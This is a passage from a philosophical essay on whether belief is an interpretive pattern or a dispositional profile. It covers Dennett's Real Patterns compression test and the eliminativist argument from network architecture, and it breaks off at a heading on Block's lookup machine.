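We can find beliefs and desires to fit the behaviour of anything. Dennett imagines ascribing to his lectern the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and the desire to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but everyone already knew it would, and he chose the belief and desire to fit. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that a good explanation by beliefs and desires should be accurate, yield predictions in many circumstances that we can specify independently, and make those predictions easy to derive. "The apple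 wants to fall" is easy to use, but we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall. By contrast, if a friend wants coffee, we can predict that she will buy some, that she won't want more after several cups, and that she may want it again tomorrow.

Dennett concludes that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by taking the stance is a believer, and that it believes whatever the most predictive interpretation ascribes to it. He doesn't exclude thermostats, though he thinks their beliefs are extremely thin. A thermostat has a state that one might call the belief that the room is too cold, but the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank if someone connected it differently. If it could also see people shivering, buy its own fuel, and conclude that it is probably somewhere cold when it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, it could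 do far fewer other jobs, so its states could be about fewer other things. A bare list of dispositions leaves open what makes a belief about Napoleon a belief about him. Dennett's answer is that the interpretation assigns the content, and the believer's many connections with the world limit which interpretations will work.

Interpretivists disagree about what evidence the interpreter may use. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces the disagreement to two 1970s papers on "radical interpretation", the task of working out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. Donald Davidson allowed his interpreter to use only behaviour, while David Lewis allowed his to use every physical fact about the person, including what goes on in the brain. Chalmers places Dennett in Davidson's tradition and thinks approaches like Lewis's have gradually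 displaced theirs.

### What the Martians would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a difficulty for Dennett. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from the physics of particles alone. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. This seems to imply that people are believers only from the point of view of creatures too limited to do the physics.

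Dennett replies that these Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But he or another broker could have placed the order with different movements or words, and the effect on the market would have been much the same. Someone who doesn't see this doesn't understand the transaction, just as someone who thinks that only one device could serve as a spark plug doesn't understand the engine.

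He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and says, "Oh, hello dear. You're coming home early?" She asks whether her husband is bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the whole journey, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away. The human's success looks like magic to him. Dennett points out a flaw in his own story, since a Martian who competes against a human is already treating the human as someone with beliefs and a wish to win.

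The Martians could reply that they can calculate the result of any variation, so they miss no particular fact. But they have no reason to group all those different finger movements together. The example is convincing if such a grouping can be an objective feature of the world, and to show that it can, Dennett needed an account of what makes a pattern real.

### The compression test

Ten years later, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, borrowed a test from information theory. One can always transmit data item by item, which he calls sending the bit map. He counts a pattern in the data as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find that description. The idea comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description much shorter than the series will reproduce it.

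Dennett's example is a set of six pictures (frames A to F), each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row as ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which makes five black squares, a pattern he calls "bar code". The program also spoiled some dots at random. Notes on the reprint in Bedau and Humphreys (2008), *Emergence*, give the noise in the six frames as 25, 10, 25, 1, 33 and 50 per cent, in order. The squares are impossible to see in frame F.

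The bit map of a frame takes 900 bits, one for each dot. The alternative is to describe the bar code and then identify the dots that depart from it. One could list their positions, but each position takes almost ten bits, so at 10 per cent noise the ninety positions would use up nearly all of the 900. It is cheaper to number all the possible sets of wrong dots and send the number of the actual set. If there are nine wrong dots, there are about 2⁷⁰ possible sets, so the number takes about 70 bits. In general, if a fraction p of the dots are wrong, the corrections cost roughly 900 × H(p) bits, where H is the binary entropy:

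H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

H is 0 when no dots are wrong and reaches its maximum of 1 when half of them are. Describing the bar code also takes some bits. The number depends on the coding system, but we can use 50 as an illustration.

| Frame | Wrong dots | Corrections (bits) | With 50 bits for the bar code | Saving on 900 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 | 123 | 777 |
| B | 10% | 422 | 472 | 428 |
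| A and C | 25% | 730 | 780 | 120 |
| E | 33% | 823 | 873 | 27 |
| F | 50% | 900 | 950 | none (50 bits longer) |

On these figures, there is no saving above about 36 per cent noise. Frame E only just passes and F fails, although the same program produced both. Dennett accepts this result because he thinks there is something contradictory about a pattern that nobody could discern even in principle.

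A general system for naming frames would need a name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames of 900 dots, so its longest names would take as many bits as the bit map. Naming a frame "F" and transmitting that single letter therefore doesn't beat the test.

People don't always want an exact copy. For some purposes it is enough to say "bar code with 25 per cent noise", which describes A and C equally well although their wrong dots differ. For others, "bar code" is enough. Belief ascriptions are similarly loose. Nobody who says that Joe believes there is beer in the fridge also lists the occasions when he will act as though there were none. *Computational Mechanics* (1999), a paper on the mathematics of patterns, interprets Dennett as describing emergent phenomena in general as patterns that allow a large reduction in complexity with a small loss of accuracy.

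### Chess in the Game of Life

Dennett uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life to extend his point from patterns of dots to people. The game is played on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Suppose the only cells on are three in a horizontal row. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it turns off. The cells directly above and below the middle each have three, so they turn on. The row has become a column, and at the next step it turns back into a row.

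A shape of five cells called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. No cell moves, but anyone watching will soon talk about gliders moving and "eaters" destroying them in four ticks. Describing the grid this way makes prediction much faster but riskier, because stray debris can break a glider. Enthusiasts have shown that one could build a universal computer from such parts. A self-reproducing version would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide.

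A universal computer built in the Game of Life can play chess. Someone who didn't know what it was would see a haze of dots. Someone who knew how the dots encoded chess moves could work out White's best move and use it to predict the next stream of gliders. Making the same prediction from the basic rule would require tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

The saving here is slightly different from the one in the frames. Talk of chess lets someone predict the moves from a position on a board, without knowing the state of every cell or doing all the calculation. It doesn't shorten the complete description of everything that will happen, which the rule and the starting state already give. Wallace's *Everett and Structure* (2001), a paper on quantum mechanics, restates "Dennett's criterion" in a way that suits this example better. On that version, a pattern is real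 if theories that include it explain well and predict reliably.

### Rival patterns and indeterminacy

If a pattern only has to be useful for prediction to count as real, the same data can contain several real patterns. Dennett imagines that Jones sees a bar code pattern in a noisy frame of dots and uses it to bet on the next dot, allowing for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and allows for only 5 per cent errors. Brown claims that his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he makes just as much money with less work, because he can place more bets. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that choosing between them is a practical matter of weighing the losses from errors against the effort of calculation.

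Dennett's more troubling case concerns a woman called Ella. Brown and Jones have each worked out an interpretation of her beliefs and desires, and the two mostly agree. Where they differ, sometimes one makes the better prediction and sometimes the other, and there may be no pattern in these successes that either man could use to improve his interpretation. Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can attribute his error to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett says there need be no deeper fact that settles which of them described her real beliefs.

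Davidson also allowed that different interpretations could be equally good, but he compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the differences, because equally good interpretations can predict different behaviour, while the two scales never give different predictions about whether water will freeze. He accepts this because he thinks beliefs are just what good interpretations describe. If two interpretations do equally well in the long run, only some further fact, such as a sentence in Ella's brain, could make one of them correct, and he doesn't think there has to be such a fact.

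Some interpretations still fail. If someone insists that Ella didn't believe the gun was loaded because she took the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and then has to invent a fantasy to explain her mistake, his interpretation is failing. Dennett also concedes that in the last moments a close look at the details would favour Brown. He calls this a descent to the level of design or physics, which neither interpreter was using. Many people would say instead that those details showed what she had believed and wanted all along.

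Nobody has produced two such interpretations of an actual person. In *True Believers*, Dennett called the possibility practically negligible for human beings, though important in theory. He endorsed a comparison with codebreaking, where a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. A lifetime of behaviour is like a very long message, so it is unlikely to support two unrelated interpretations. Smaller indeterminacies are much more plausible. Dennett finds them wherever people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, and says that in these cases there is no fact of the matter about exactly what the person believes.

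### Between Fodor and Churchland

Jerry Fodor and Paul Churchland agreed with Dennett that ascribing beliefs is an excellent way to predict people's behaviour. As Dennett presents him, Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour also appears, with less noise, as a pattern of sentences in the brain. Similarly, the program that produced the six frames contained a perfect bar code, to which it added noise.

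Dennett made a second set of pictures to show another way a sharp pattern can arise. He began with black dots scattered thickly around five centres and thinly between them, with no edges. Then he repeatedly placed a slit three dots high at a random position and gave all the dots in it the colour of the majority. Fairly crisp bars emerged, although no step specified a bar. He suggests that language sharpens beliefs and desires in a similar way. A customer who orders baked beans would be startled if the waiter asked, "How many?" She could name a number, but she had no desire that precise until he asked. People who put their convictions into sentences may likewise make them more exact than they were before.

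This shows that Fodor's explanation is optional, which is all Dennett wanted to show. Dennett separates the empirical claim that there is a real pattern in people's behaviour from the empirical claim that another pattern of roughly the same form in their brains produces it. He regards the first as established beyond doubt. He considers the second a hypothesis worth pursuing, because a finite brain copes with an almost unlimited range of new situations, and human language is the only model anyone has of a system of representation that can do this. The first claim would still be true if the second turned out to be false.

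Churchland expected neuroscientists to discover a pattern so much better than beliefs and desires that people would stop using those concepts to explain behaviour. Dennett grants that a detailed enough account of the brain would predict more, but it would become harder to use as it came closer to listing every neuron. He offers to bet that no replacement will be better overall. This reply is weaker than it looks, because an eliminativist can accept that people will keep talking about beliefs for convenience. Dennett's better defence is that one real pattern doesn't exclude another. Belief could still be a real pattern even if a theory of the brain were superior, much as Jones's bar code and Brown's more complicated pattern can both be real.

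### Whether a useful description is a true one

Dennett had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points that no one could find by cutting an object open. The philosopher Peter Smith objected that such comparisons would make beliefs useful fictions, whereas Dennett claims that the pattern is really there. Treating the Earth and the Moon as two point masses, for example, is useful but strictly false.

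Dennett's first answer is that good abstractions are useful and pointless ones are not. He defines his "lost sock centre" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but nobody has any reason to take it seriously, whereas centres of gravity help to describe real forces. His second answer is that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but their choice doesn't affect whether its predictions come true. Astrologers also find elaborate patterns in human affairs, but nobody has become rich by betting on them, which suggests that those patterns don't predict well.

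Dennett also denies that such patterns have no causal power. A restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing what the sign means to passers-by affects the crowd more than changing its colour does, and experiments can test this. For Dennett, finding a predictive pattern like this means finding a causal power. This gives beliefs a firmer role in explaining behaviour than they would have if they only summarised tendencies, although Fodor could still ask what mechanism is at work in each passer-by.

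These answers refute the charge that beliefs exist only in the mind of the observer. But the compression test still seems too easy to pass, because saving a single bit is enough. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how realist Dennett's account is, and proposes that a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can compute a faithful interpretation of the system as having it. A contrived reading of the lectern's molecules as a game of chess would presumably need a very long program. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues, in its account of understanding, that a short description should also capture regularities that persist when conditions change, because it may otherwise exploit accidents of one sample. For example, an interpretation of Ella that fits everything she has done so far is of little use if it fails as soon as she moves to another town.

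A sceptic can grant all this and still ask whether the pattern is belief. *Everett and Structure* allows that one might say a chess computer only "pseudo-believes" things, and that explanations in those terms would be no less important. Chalmers also leaves the question open by calling the state of being interpretable as a believer "quasi-belief". Dennett's arguments show that there is something for belief ascriptions to describe. To conclude that it is belief, one also has to accept that ordinary talk of belief was never meant to describe anything more.

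### How interpretivism differs from dispositionalism

An interpretivist of Dennett's kind and a dispositionalist will give the same verdict on most ordinary beliefs, but they reach it by different routes.

Interpretivists attribute beliefs by assuming that an agent is rational and working out what it ought to believe, want and do. On this view, a creature whose behaviour made no sense as the pursuit of any goal would have no beliefs. Dispositionalists ask only what is characteristic of someone with the belief, which need not be rational. Ryle's skater, who believes the ice is thin, shudders as well as skating warily. Shuddering does nothing to keep her out of the water, but it is just as much a part of the belief's dispositional profile.

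For Dennett, a pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it. He mentions an interpreter to specify the kind of pattern he means, which is one that a user of the intentional stance could exploit. Schwitzgebel's definition doesn't mention an interpreter, though he too lets people's interests matter. Whether the child believes that the Pilgrims landed in 1620 depends on how good a match the teacher needs, but everyone can agree on what the child is disposed to do. Brown and Jones, by contrast, disagree about what Ella is disposed to do. If she has a settled disposition to kill herself in the circumstances that arise, a dispositionalist will say that Jones was wrong about it, whatever the overall merits of his scheme.

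Liberal dispositionalists count conscious experience as relevant to belief, while interpretivists and narrow dispositionalists do not. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretivism does not require consciousness. If two people behaved exactly alike in every possible situation but only one ever felt surprise, Dennett's interpreter would have to ascribe the same beliefs to both, while Schwitzgebel could say that the one who never felt surprise lacked part of the dispositional profile. Conversely, Strawson's weather watchers fit much of the liberal profile, but an interpreter who relies on behaviour would have nothing to predict. Lewis's interpreter might do better, because he can also examine their internal states.

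The two views also treat exceptions differently. An interpretivist can expect some errors and doesn't have to explain each one, so long as the pattern still predicts well. A dispositionalist has to consider whether something excused the failure, as stinginess excused Joe's silence about his beer, or whether the person departs from the profile. When Ben drives toward the bridge he has read is closed, an interpretivist may weigh one wrong prediction against many right ones and still say he believes it is closed. A dispositionalist needs to know whether Ben was half asleep, and what he would have done if someone had asked him where he was going.

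## The argument that architecture cannot refute belief

Ramsey, Stich and Garon reasoned from the way a network stores information to the conclusion that it has no beliefs. Anyone who thinks that belief is a profile of dispositions, or a predictive pattern in behaviour, can resist that inference with a short argument of her own:

1. Believing P is having the dispositional profile for P, or behaving in the pattern that an ascription of the belief predicts.
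2. The format in which a system stores information does not settle whether it has that profile or shows that pattern.
3. The eliminativist's finding concerns only the format of storage.
4. Therefore the finding cannot show that there are no beliefs.

In *Do True Believers Exist?*, a later reply to the philosopher Andy Clark, Stich concedes that this argument works for anyone who accepts its first premise. He says that on the kind of account Dennett often seems to endorse, if a creature behaves in the right way, no discovery about the mechanisms behind its behaviour could show that it has no beliefs.

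The eliminativists' own example supports the second premise. In the early 1970s psychologists modelled memory as a semantic network, in which every stored proposition has its own labelled node, so a modeller can delete one proposition without changing the others. Someone could build such a model to judge the same sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish as Network A, and the two would give the same answers despite having very different kinds of storage. A system can also have the right kind of storage without the dispositions, as Andi did when a stored sentence about giraffes had no influence on her.

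We knew that people had these dispositions long before anyone had a theory of memory. People who see a dark sky take umbrellas, expect rain and feel surprised if the day stays dry. If neuroscientists discover that human memory is widely distributed, they will have learned how people with these dispositions store information, and people will still have them.

Not every interpretivist can use the argument. For Lewis, the best interpretation of a person depends partly on facts about her brain, so the format of storage might help determine what she believes. The argument works for philosophers who leave such facts out of their definition of belief, as Dennett and Schwitzgebel do.

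### Part of belief or evidence about belief

The argument supports constitutive indifference, the claim that architecture is no part of what belief is, but not evidential indifference, the claim that architecture provides no evidence about whether a system has beliefs. Similarly, being soluble is just being disposed to dissolve, yet a chemist may be able to predict from a substance's structure that it will dissolve in water.

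The difference is easy to state in terms of probability. Let B stand for "the system believes P", D for a complete description of its dispositions, and A for a description of its architecture. Constitutive indifference implies that

P(B | D, A) = P(B | D).

In words, once we know all the dispositions, learning about the architecture should not change our estimate. Evidential indifference requires something much stronger:

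P(B | A) = P(B).

The second equation implies that learning about the architecture should not change our estimate even when we know little about the dispositions. It can be false even if the first is true, because nobody ever has the complete description D. An observer sees only some of the system's responses, and knowing how the system works helps her predict the others.

Suppose she is testing two machines, Network A and a list of the same sixteen propositions, each marked true or false. Both get all sixteen right. If she then finds out which machine is the list, she can predict that it will have no answer to "Cats have legs", which isn't on it. Ramsey and colleagues report that Network A, however, correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", although they had trained it on neither. So she could learn about dispositions she hadn't tested by finding out how the machines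 store information.

Schwitzgebel leaves room for architecture to serve as evidence when he says that low-level architecture doesn't matter "as long as it robustly supports this dispositional pattern". A dispositional profile covers many situations that will never arise, so anyone who ascribes a belief is extrapolating. We extrapolate confidently with other people, partly because they are built like us and have behaved like us for years. We have less evidence about an unfamiliar machine, so examining its internals is more worthwhile.

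An eliminativist could therefore give up the claim that discrete storage is part of what belief is, and argue instead that systems without it are unlikely to have the right dispositions. This argument would not work against human beings, because the evidence that people have these dispositions is much stronger than any inference from how they store information. It might work against a machine that people have tested only briefly.

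The same distinction helps with an argument that the philosopher Martin Davies gave in 1991. Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can infer that each of them is unmarried. Davies held that both inferences come from one capacity, her mastery of the concept of a bachelor, and that a single mechanism must produce them. Distributed networks often have no such mechanism. For example, a network's pattern of activity for coffee in a cup may resemble its pattern for coffee in a jar without the two sharing any part that stands for coffee. Davies concluded that if the brain is a network of this kind, people do not have beliefs, and that only behaviourists could avoid this conclusion.

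Egan replies that common sense includes almost no account of what mastering a concept involves, so it is compatible with a single capacity that depends on several mechanisms. If engineers found that a machine handled Oscar and Elmer by unrelated mechanisms, they would have good reason to suspect that it would fail with a third bachelor, but they would have to test it to find out. If it drew the right conclusion about every new bachelor they introduced, the separate mechanisms would be much weaker grounds for denying that it had the concept.

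### Whether the argument changes the subject

The most direct way to resist the argument is to deny that beliefs are dispositions or patterns, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do on scientific grounds in *Against dispositionalism* (2018). Another objection is that the first premise changes the meaning of "belief". If people have always used the word to mean a stored inner cause, then a dispositionalist who says that neuroscience cannot show that beliefs don't exist is like someone who defends the existence of witches by pointing to the women whom villagers accused.

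The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko argued in his 2024 book *Unreal Beliefs* that the ordinary concept of belief commits people to stored inner causes. *Defending Minimal Non-Realism* answers critics of the book by separating two parts of the concept. The first is its application criteria, the evidence people use to decide that someone has a belief, such as what Joe says about the beer and how he behaves around the fridge. Posłajko agrees that these criteria are superficial, and that dispositionalists would be more or less right if they were the whole concept. But he thinks people also conclude from this evidence that Joe has an internal state, stored in his mind, that causes him to act. He calls this second part a metaphysical commitment and thinks it is mistaken.

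Posłajko thinks people are only partly wrong about belief, and he wants to revise the concept, not abandon it. He compares beliefs to heads of state. Many people are heads of state, and diplomats have good reasons to use the category. But some are figureheads and others are near-dictators, and little of interest is true of all of them. Likewise, he thinks it can be true that someone believes P, even though the people who believe P have nothing surprising in common. He calls beliefs "non-real" for this reason, but he agrees that they exist. Even if he is right that dispositionalists have changed the concept, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs.

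Eliminativists need a further argument to get from "people say false things about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs", and Stich came to doubt that anyone could supply it. On one theory of reference, a word refers to whatever fits nearly everything people say with it. If a few mistakes left a word without a referent, beliefs would not exist, but neither would most other things our theories describe, since nearly every theory contains some mistakes. On the rival theory that Lycan favoured, a word refers to whatever kind of thing people have been dealing with all along, so hardly anything could show that beliefs don't exist. In 1990 Stich and his co-authors said that the right theory lay somewhere in between. He later decided that no theory is right in cases like this, so "there are no beliefs" is probably neither true nor false.

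This removes the threat of elimination, but if nothing settles whether "belief" still refers once people learn that there are no stored inner causes, the dispositionalist cannot conclude that beliefs have survived either. Schwitzgebel comes close to accepting this. He suspects that the ordinary idea of belief contains conflicting strands, including a tendency to think of beliefs as stored causes, and that philosophers can make it precise in more than one way. He would choose among these ways on practical grounds. The first premise is then partly a recommendation about how to use the word "belief", and someone who rejects the recommendation has no reason to accept the conclusion.

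### What people take beliefs to be

How strong a recommendation this is depends on what people mean by "belief", and there is some evidence about that. Egan thinks people take beliefs to be inner causes but have no view of how those causes are built. Egan calls this position minimalism and mentions Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit (1990) and Terence Horgan and George Graham (1991) as defenders of similar views.

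Much of Egan's evidence comes from research on children. By the age of six or seven, they use the concepts of belief, desire and intention well. Egan found no evidence that they also think every cause must have its own separate part in the brain, or that younger children make mistakes about other people's beliefs because they don't know how the mind is built. This is an argument from a lack of evidence, and children might have assumptions that nobody has asked them about. But it does show that someone can become competent with the concept of belief without being taught anything about how beliefs are stored.

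For adults, Egan cites attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. People may explain an athlete's extraordinary efforts partly by her belief that she is the best at her sport. Psychologists in this field take such explanations to be causal. The philosopher Devin Curry, who follows Ryle, objects that psychologists have assumed this without testing it. In his view, people who mention someone's beliefs are stating her reasons and describing what sort of person she is, not a mechanism.

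Much of this dispute is about the word "because". Egan compares "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" with "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded", and sees no reason to think the word works differently in the two sentences. But "because" does not always introduce a cause. Bantegnie's example, in *Dispositionalism and Realism*, is that 7 is prime because it is divisible only by 1 and itself. Posłajko replies that we can know this by reasoning alone, whereas we need experience to find out why someone quit smoking. He adds that it is simpler to read "because" causally in both of Egan's sentences. This is a good reply to Bantegnie's example, but it doesn't cover Schwitzgebel's example that a glass broke because it was fragile. People also learn this from experience, and it explains the breakage by a disposition. So we can't tell from the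 word "because" whether people think of beliefs as dispositions or as stored items.

Komorowska-Mach, in *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, agrees that people take the mind to be a real inner cause of behaviour, but denies that they divide it into separate beliefs. She compares talk of belief with talk of the weather. Someone can truly say that branches are breaking because it is windy without supposing that a thing called windiness breaks them. People also talk about degrees of belief and contradictory beliefs, and they never wonder exactly how many beliefs a friend has about a subject, which would be a natural question if they thought of beliefs as separate stored items.

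She adds that infants understand other people's actions in terms of goals before there is any evidence that they distinguish beliefs from desires. Some communities have no explicit words for "belief" or "desire" in their languages, and their members get along by paying attention to norms, social roles and bodily cues. Kalis, in *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)*, likewise argues from anthropological work that people in different cultures understand one another in many ways, some of which don't seem to involve inner causes at all. Posłajko accepts that the causal picture may be a local product of Western culture. He still maintains that Westerners talk as if beliefs were standing states that remain inactive in the mind until something activates them, though he admits that this claim is tentative and experiments could refute it.

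This evidence makes it fairly likely that people in Western cultures think of beliefs as inner causes of some kind. The eliminativist's argument also requires that people think each belief is stored separately, and there is much less evidence for that. A more direct test would be to tell people that neuroscientists had found no separately stored beliefs in anyone's brain, and ask whether they would stop saying that their friends believed things.

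Egan's minimalism also implies that the format of storage can't refute belief, but it doesn't assume that belief is a matter of dispositions. She argues that a single cause in one science may not be a single item in a more basic one. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which she says has no distinct role in biochemistry. The example is a poor one, since in the 1950s biochemists traced the disease to a change in a single amino acid, but the general point is sound. Ramsey and colleagues themselves mention that a computer may store the parts of one sentence at scattered addresses in its memory, and a user can still delete that sentence and no other. Egan also cites a simple distributed network, described by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which one can add or remove a single representation even though it has no separate location.

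However, she does not think architecture is entirely irrelevant. She imagines a robot that behaves just like a person because Martian scientists control its movements and speech from a distance. She says the robot may have no beliefs, because its behaviour comes from the Martians' beliefs and desires. To agree, a dispositionalist would have to show that the robot lacks the relevant dispositions, or that those dispositions belong to the Martians.

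### Alice's two reasons

If people do think of beliefs and desires as causes, a dispositionalist has to explain how one reason can move someone to act while another does nothing. Ramsey and colleagues give the example of Alice, who wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do it from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be there. Either reason would be enough to make her go. She goes, and she may have gone only to see the assistant, with the e-mail playing no part. If she had not wanted to see him, she might still have gone to send the e-mail.

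The difficulty is that Alice has both desires and both beliefs the whole time, and either pair would lead us to expect her trip to the office. A representationalist can say that one set of stored representations helped produce her decision while the other was inactive. But if her memory is like Network A, it has no separate part for the e-mail, and so no such part could have been inactive.

Clark tried to solve this with a counterfactual test, on which a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Suppose Stich sees a car crash and dials 999. He wouldn't have dialled if he hadn't believed there had been a crash, but he would have dialled whether or not he believed that cats have fur, so only the belief about the crash was a cause. We can apply this test however thoroughly the network mixes up what it stores. But it fails when someone has two sufficient reasons,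 as Stich points out with the case of Inspector Clouseau. If Alice had not wanted to see her assistant, she would still have gone to the office to send e-mail, so by Clark's test her wish to see him was not a cause. The same reasoning rules out the e-mail, so Alice seems to have gone for no reason.

According to Jackson and Pettit's theory of program explanation, a general property can explain an event even though something more specific produces it. In one of their examples, a closed glass flask cracks when the water inside it boils. Particular molecules struck the glass and broke it, but it is still true and informative to say that the flask cracked because the water was boiling, since at that temperature some molecules or other would have broken it. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the crack, meaning that it ensures that some more basic cause will produce it.

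Alice's wish to see her assistant could explain her trip in the same way. Whatever her neurons were doing, someone with that wish and the matching belief would have had some process in her brain that took her to the office. This is a good account of how a disposition can explain behaviour without being one of the parts that produce it. But it doesn't tell us which reason Alice acted on, because both reasons program for the trip. To say that she acted on only one, we would have to connect the process that took place with that reason and not the other, and we still don't know what would make that connection.

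Schwitzgebel's fragile glass suggests a better reply, because one disposition can operate while another does not. Suppose a sugar ornament, which is both brittle and soluble, is left on a garden wall and is gone the next morning. Sharp fragments on the path would show that it fell and shattered, while a sticky patch on the wall would show that it dissolved in the rain. Both dispositions depend on the same crystals, yet only one of them was responsible. So Ramsey and colleagues are too quick to infer that, because a network's dispositions have no separate parts, one could never be active while another was idle.

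The sugar leaves different remains in the two cases, but Alice takes the same walk whichever reason she acts on. As with Clouseau, her reactions to news can show which one it is. Hearing that her assistant is ill will make her hesitate if she is going to see him, but not if she is going only to send e-mail. When she arrives, she may go first to his desk or to her computer, and she may feel disappointed if he isn't there. Clark tested only whether she would still have gone, so his test missed these differences. What Alice says about her reasons is also evidence, but weaker. Komorowska-Mach cites studies that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, in which people had trouble explaining their own behaviour.

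A dispositionalist can also appeal to Alice's thoughts. Wanting to see her assistant is a lasting state, but thinking "I must catch him before lunch" as she picks up her coat is an event. If that thought led her to leave, and she didn't think about e-mail at all, then she left to see her assistant. Ramsey and colleagues considered something like this when they discussed Network A's temporary patterns of activity. They replied that such patterns can't be beliefs, because people go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials for years without thinking about it. But nobody has to identify the lasting belief with the passing thought. Egan says that in a network the strengths of the connections might explain someone's lasting beliefs, while current activity explains the ones at work on a particular occasion. Network A illustrates this poorly because it takes in one proposition, gives one answer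 and stops, whereas Alice has a series of thoughts, and one can lead to another.

Part of the objection still holds, as it did with Clouseau. If Alice walks to the office in a daze, without thinking about either errand, and would have reacted the same way to any news, the dispositionalist has to deny that there is any fact about which reason moved her.

The replies also had to mention what went on in Alice while she was deciding, such as which thought came to her and what it led to. Her dispositions beforehand don't settle that. So even if having a belief is only a matter of dispositions, acting on a belief involves more, and an account of it may need facts about how the system processes information. This limits architecture indifference, but it gives the eliminativist much less than she wants. Even if, because of how the brain works, there is often no answer to which reason moved someone,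 Alice still believes that her assistant is at the office.

### How shared storage could damage belief

According to the third premise, the eliminativist has discovered only the format of storage. But the format can affect how a system behaves when it learns something new. In Network A, correcting one answer disturbs others because they share weights. A training step on one proposition changes each hidden unit's total input for any other proposition in proportion to the number of 1s their codes share, ignoring the change in the unit's bias, which is the same for every proposition.

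Suppose the network has learned the original sixteen propositions and is then trained for one step on "Fish have eggs", the proposition that distinguished Network B. The table shows how many 1s it shares with some of the other propositions.

| Proposition | Correct answer | 1s in common with "Fish have eggs" |
|---|---|---|
| Fish have eggs | true | 7 |
| Fish have fins | true | 5 |
| Fish have legs | false | 5 |
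| Dogs have fur | true | 3 |
| Cats have paws | true | 2 |

A training step that changes a hidden unit's input for "Fish have eggs" by seven units changes it for "Fish have legs" by five in the same direction. The input for every other proposition also moves in that direction, because the codes for all three animals begin with two 1s. If the hidden units are of the common kind whose output lies between 0 and 1, a small step that raises the network's output for "Fish have eggs" also raises it for the other sixteen propositions, including the six false ones. One small step may do no harm, but if training continued on this proposition alone, the network could eventually start to accept that fish have legs.

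Ramsey and colleagues avoided this problem by training Network B on all seventeen propositions together, so the training kept correcting any damage to the other answers. Their critics objected that people don't learn this way. If someone tells Henry once that the car keys are in the refrigerator, he will remember it without relearning everything else he knows. Ramsey and colleagues did not try to answer this objection in detail, because their claim was only conditional.

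The objection matters to a dispositionalist in a different way. Imagine a person whose memory worked like Network A's, and who learned that fish have eggs without reviewing anything else she knew. If she then began to say that fish have legs, and was no longer surprised by a picture of a fish with feet, she would have lost much of the dispositional profile for believing that fish have no legs, even though nobody had given her any evidence about legs. Schwitzgebel holds that believing something partly consists in having dispositions that stay fairly stable unless contrary evidence turns up, and hers would change with every unrelated lesson. If the interference were bad enough, the way she stored information would leave her with hardly any beliefs.

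The dispositionalist therefore has to keep a small part of what propositional modularity required, namely that a believer must usually be able to change her mind about one thing without changing it at random about others. This requirement concerns her behavior, so any kind of storage that lets her meet it will do.

Shared storage can also help a system behave like a believer. Network A accepted "Cats have legs" without having been trained on it because its weights carried over what it had learned from similar propositions, including "Dogs have legs". The same overlap could also spoil old answers, so we can't tell from distributed storage alone whether a system has stable dispositions. We would also need to know how similar the codes for different propositions are, how the system learns, and whether it goes over old material while it learns new things. In a language model, this kind of interference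 is a danger when developers train the model further, but not when a user tells it where her keys are, because that only adds to its context window.

With people, we reason from what they believe to how their memory must work. Henry can learn where his keys are and still know that fish have no legs. If human memory is distributed, it must have some way to limit how much new learning interferes with old, and a model that can't do the same is not an accurate model of Henry's memory.

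## Systems that behave like believers but are built wrongly

The way Network A stores information mattered to the dispositionalist only because it could eventually affect what the network does. Philosophers have also imagined systems that behave exactly like believers in every possible situation, but work in such a way that few people would credit them with any thoughts. If any of these systems has no beliefs, then behaving like a believer isn't enough for belief. In that case, architecture indifference, the thesis that how a system stores or processes information is no part of what makes it a believer, may be false.

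### Block's lookup machine

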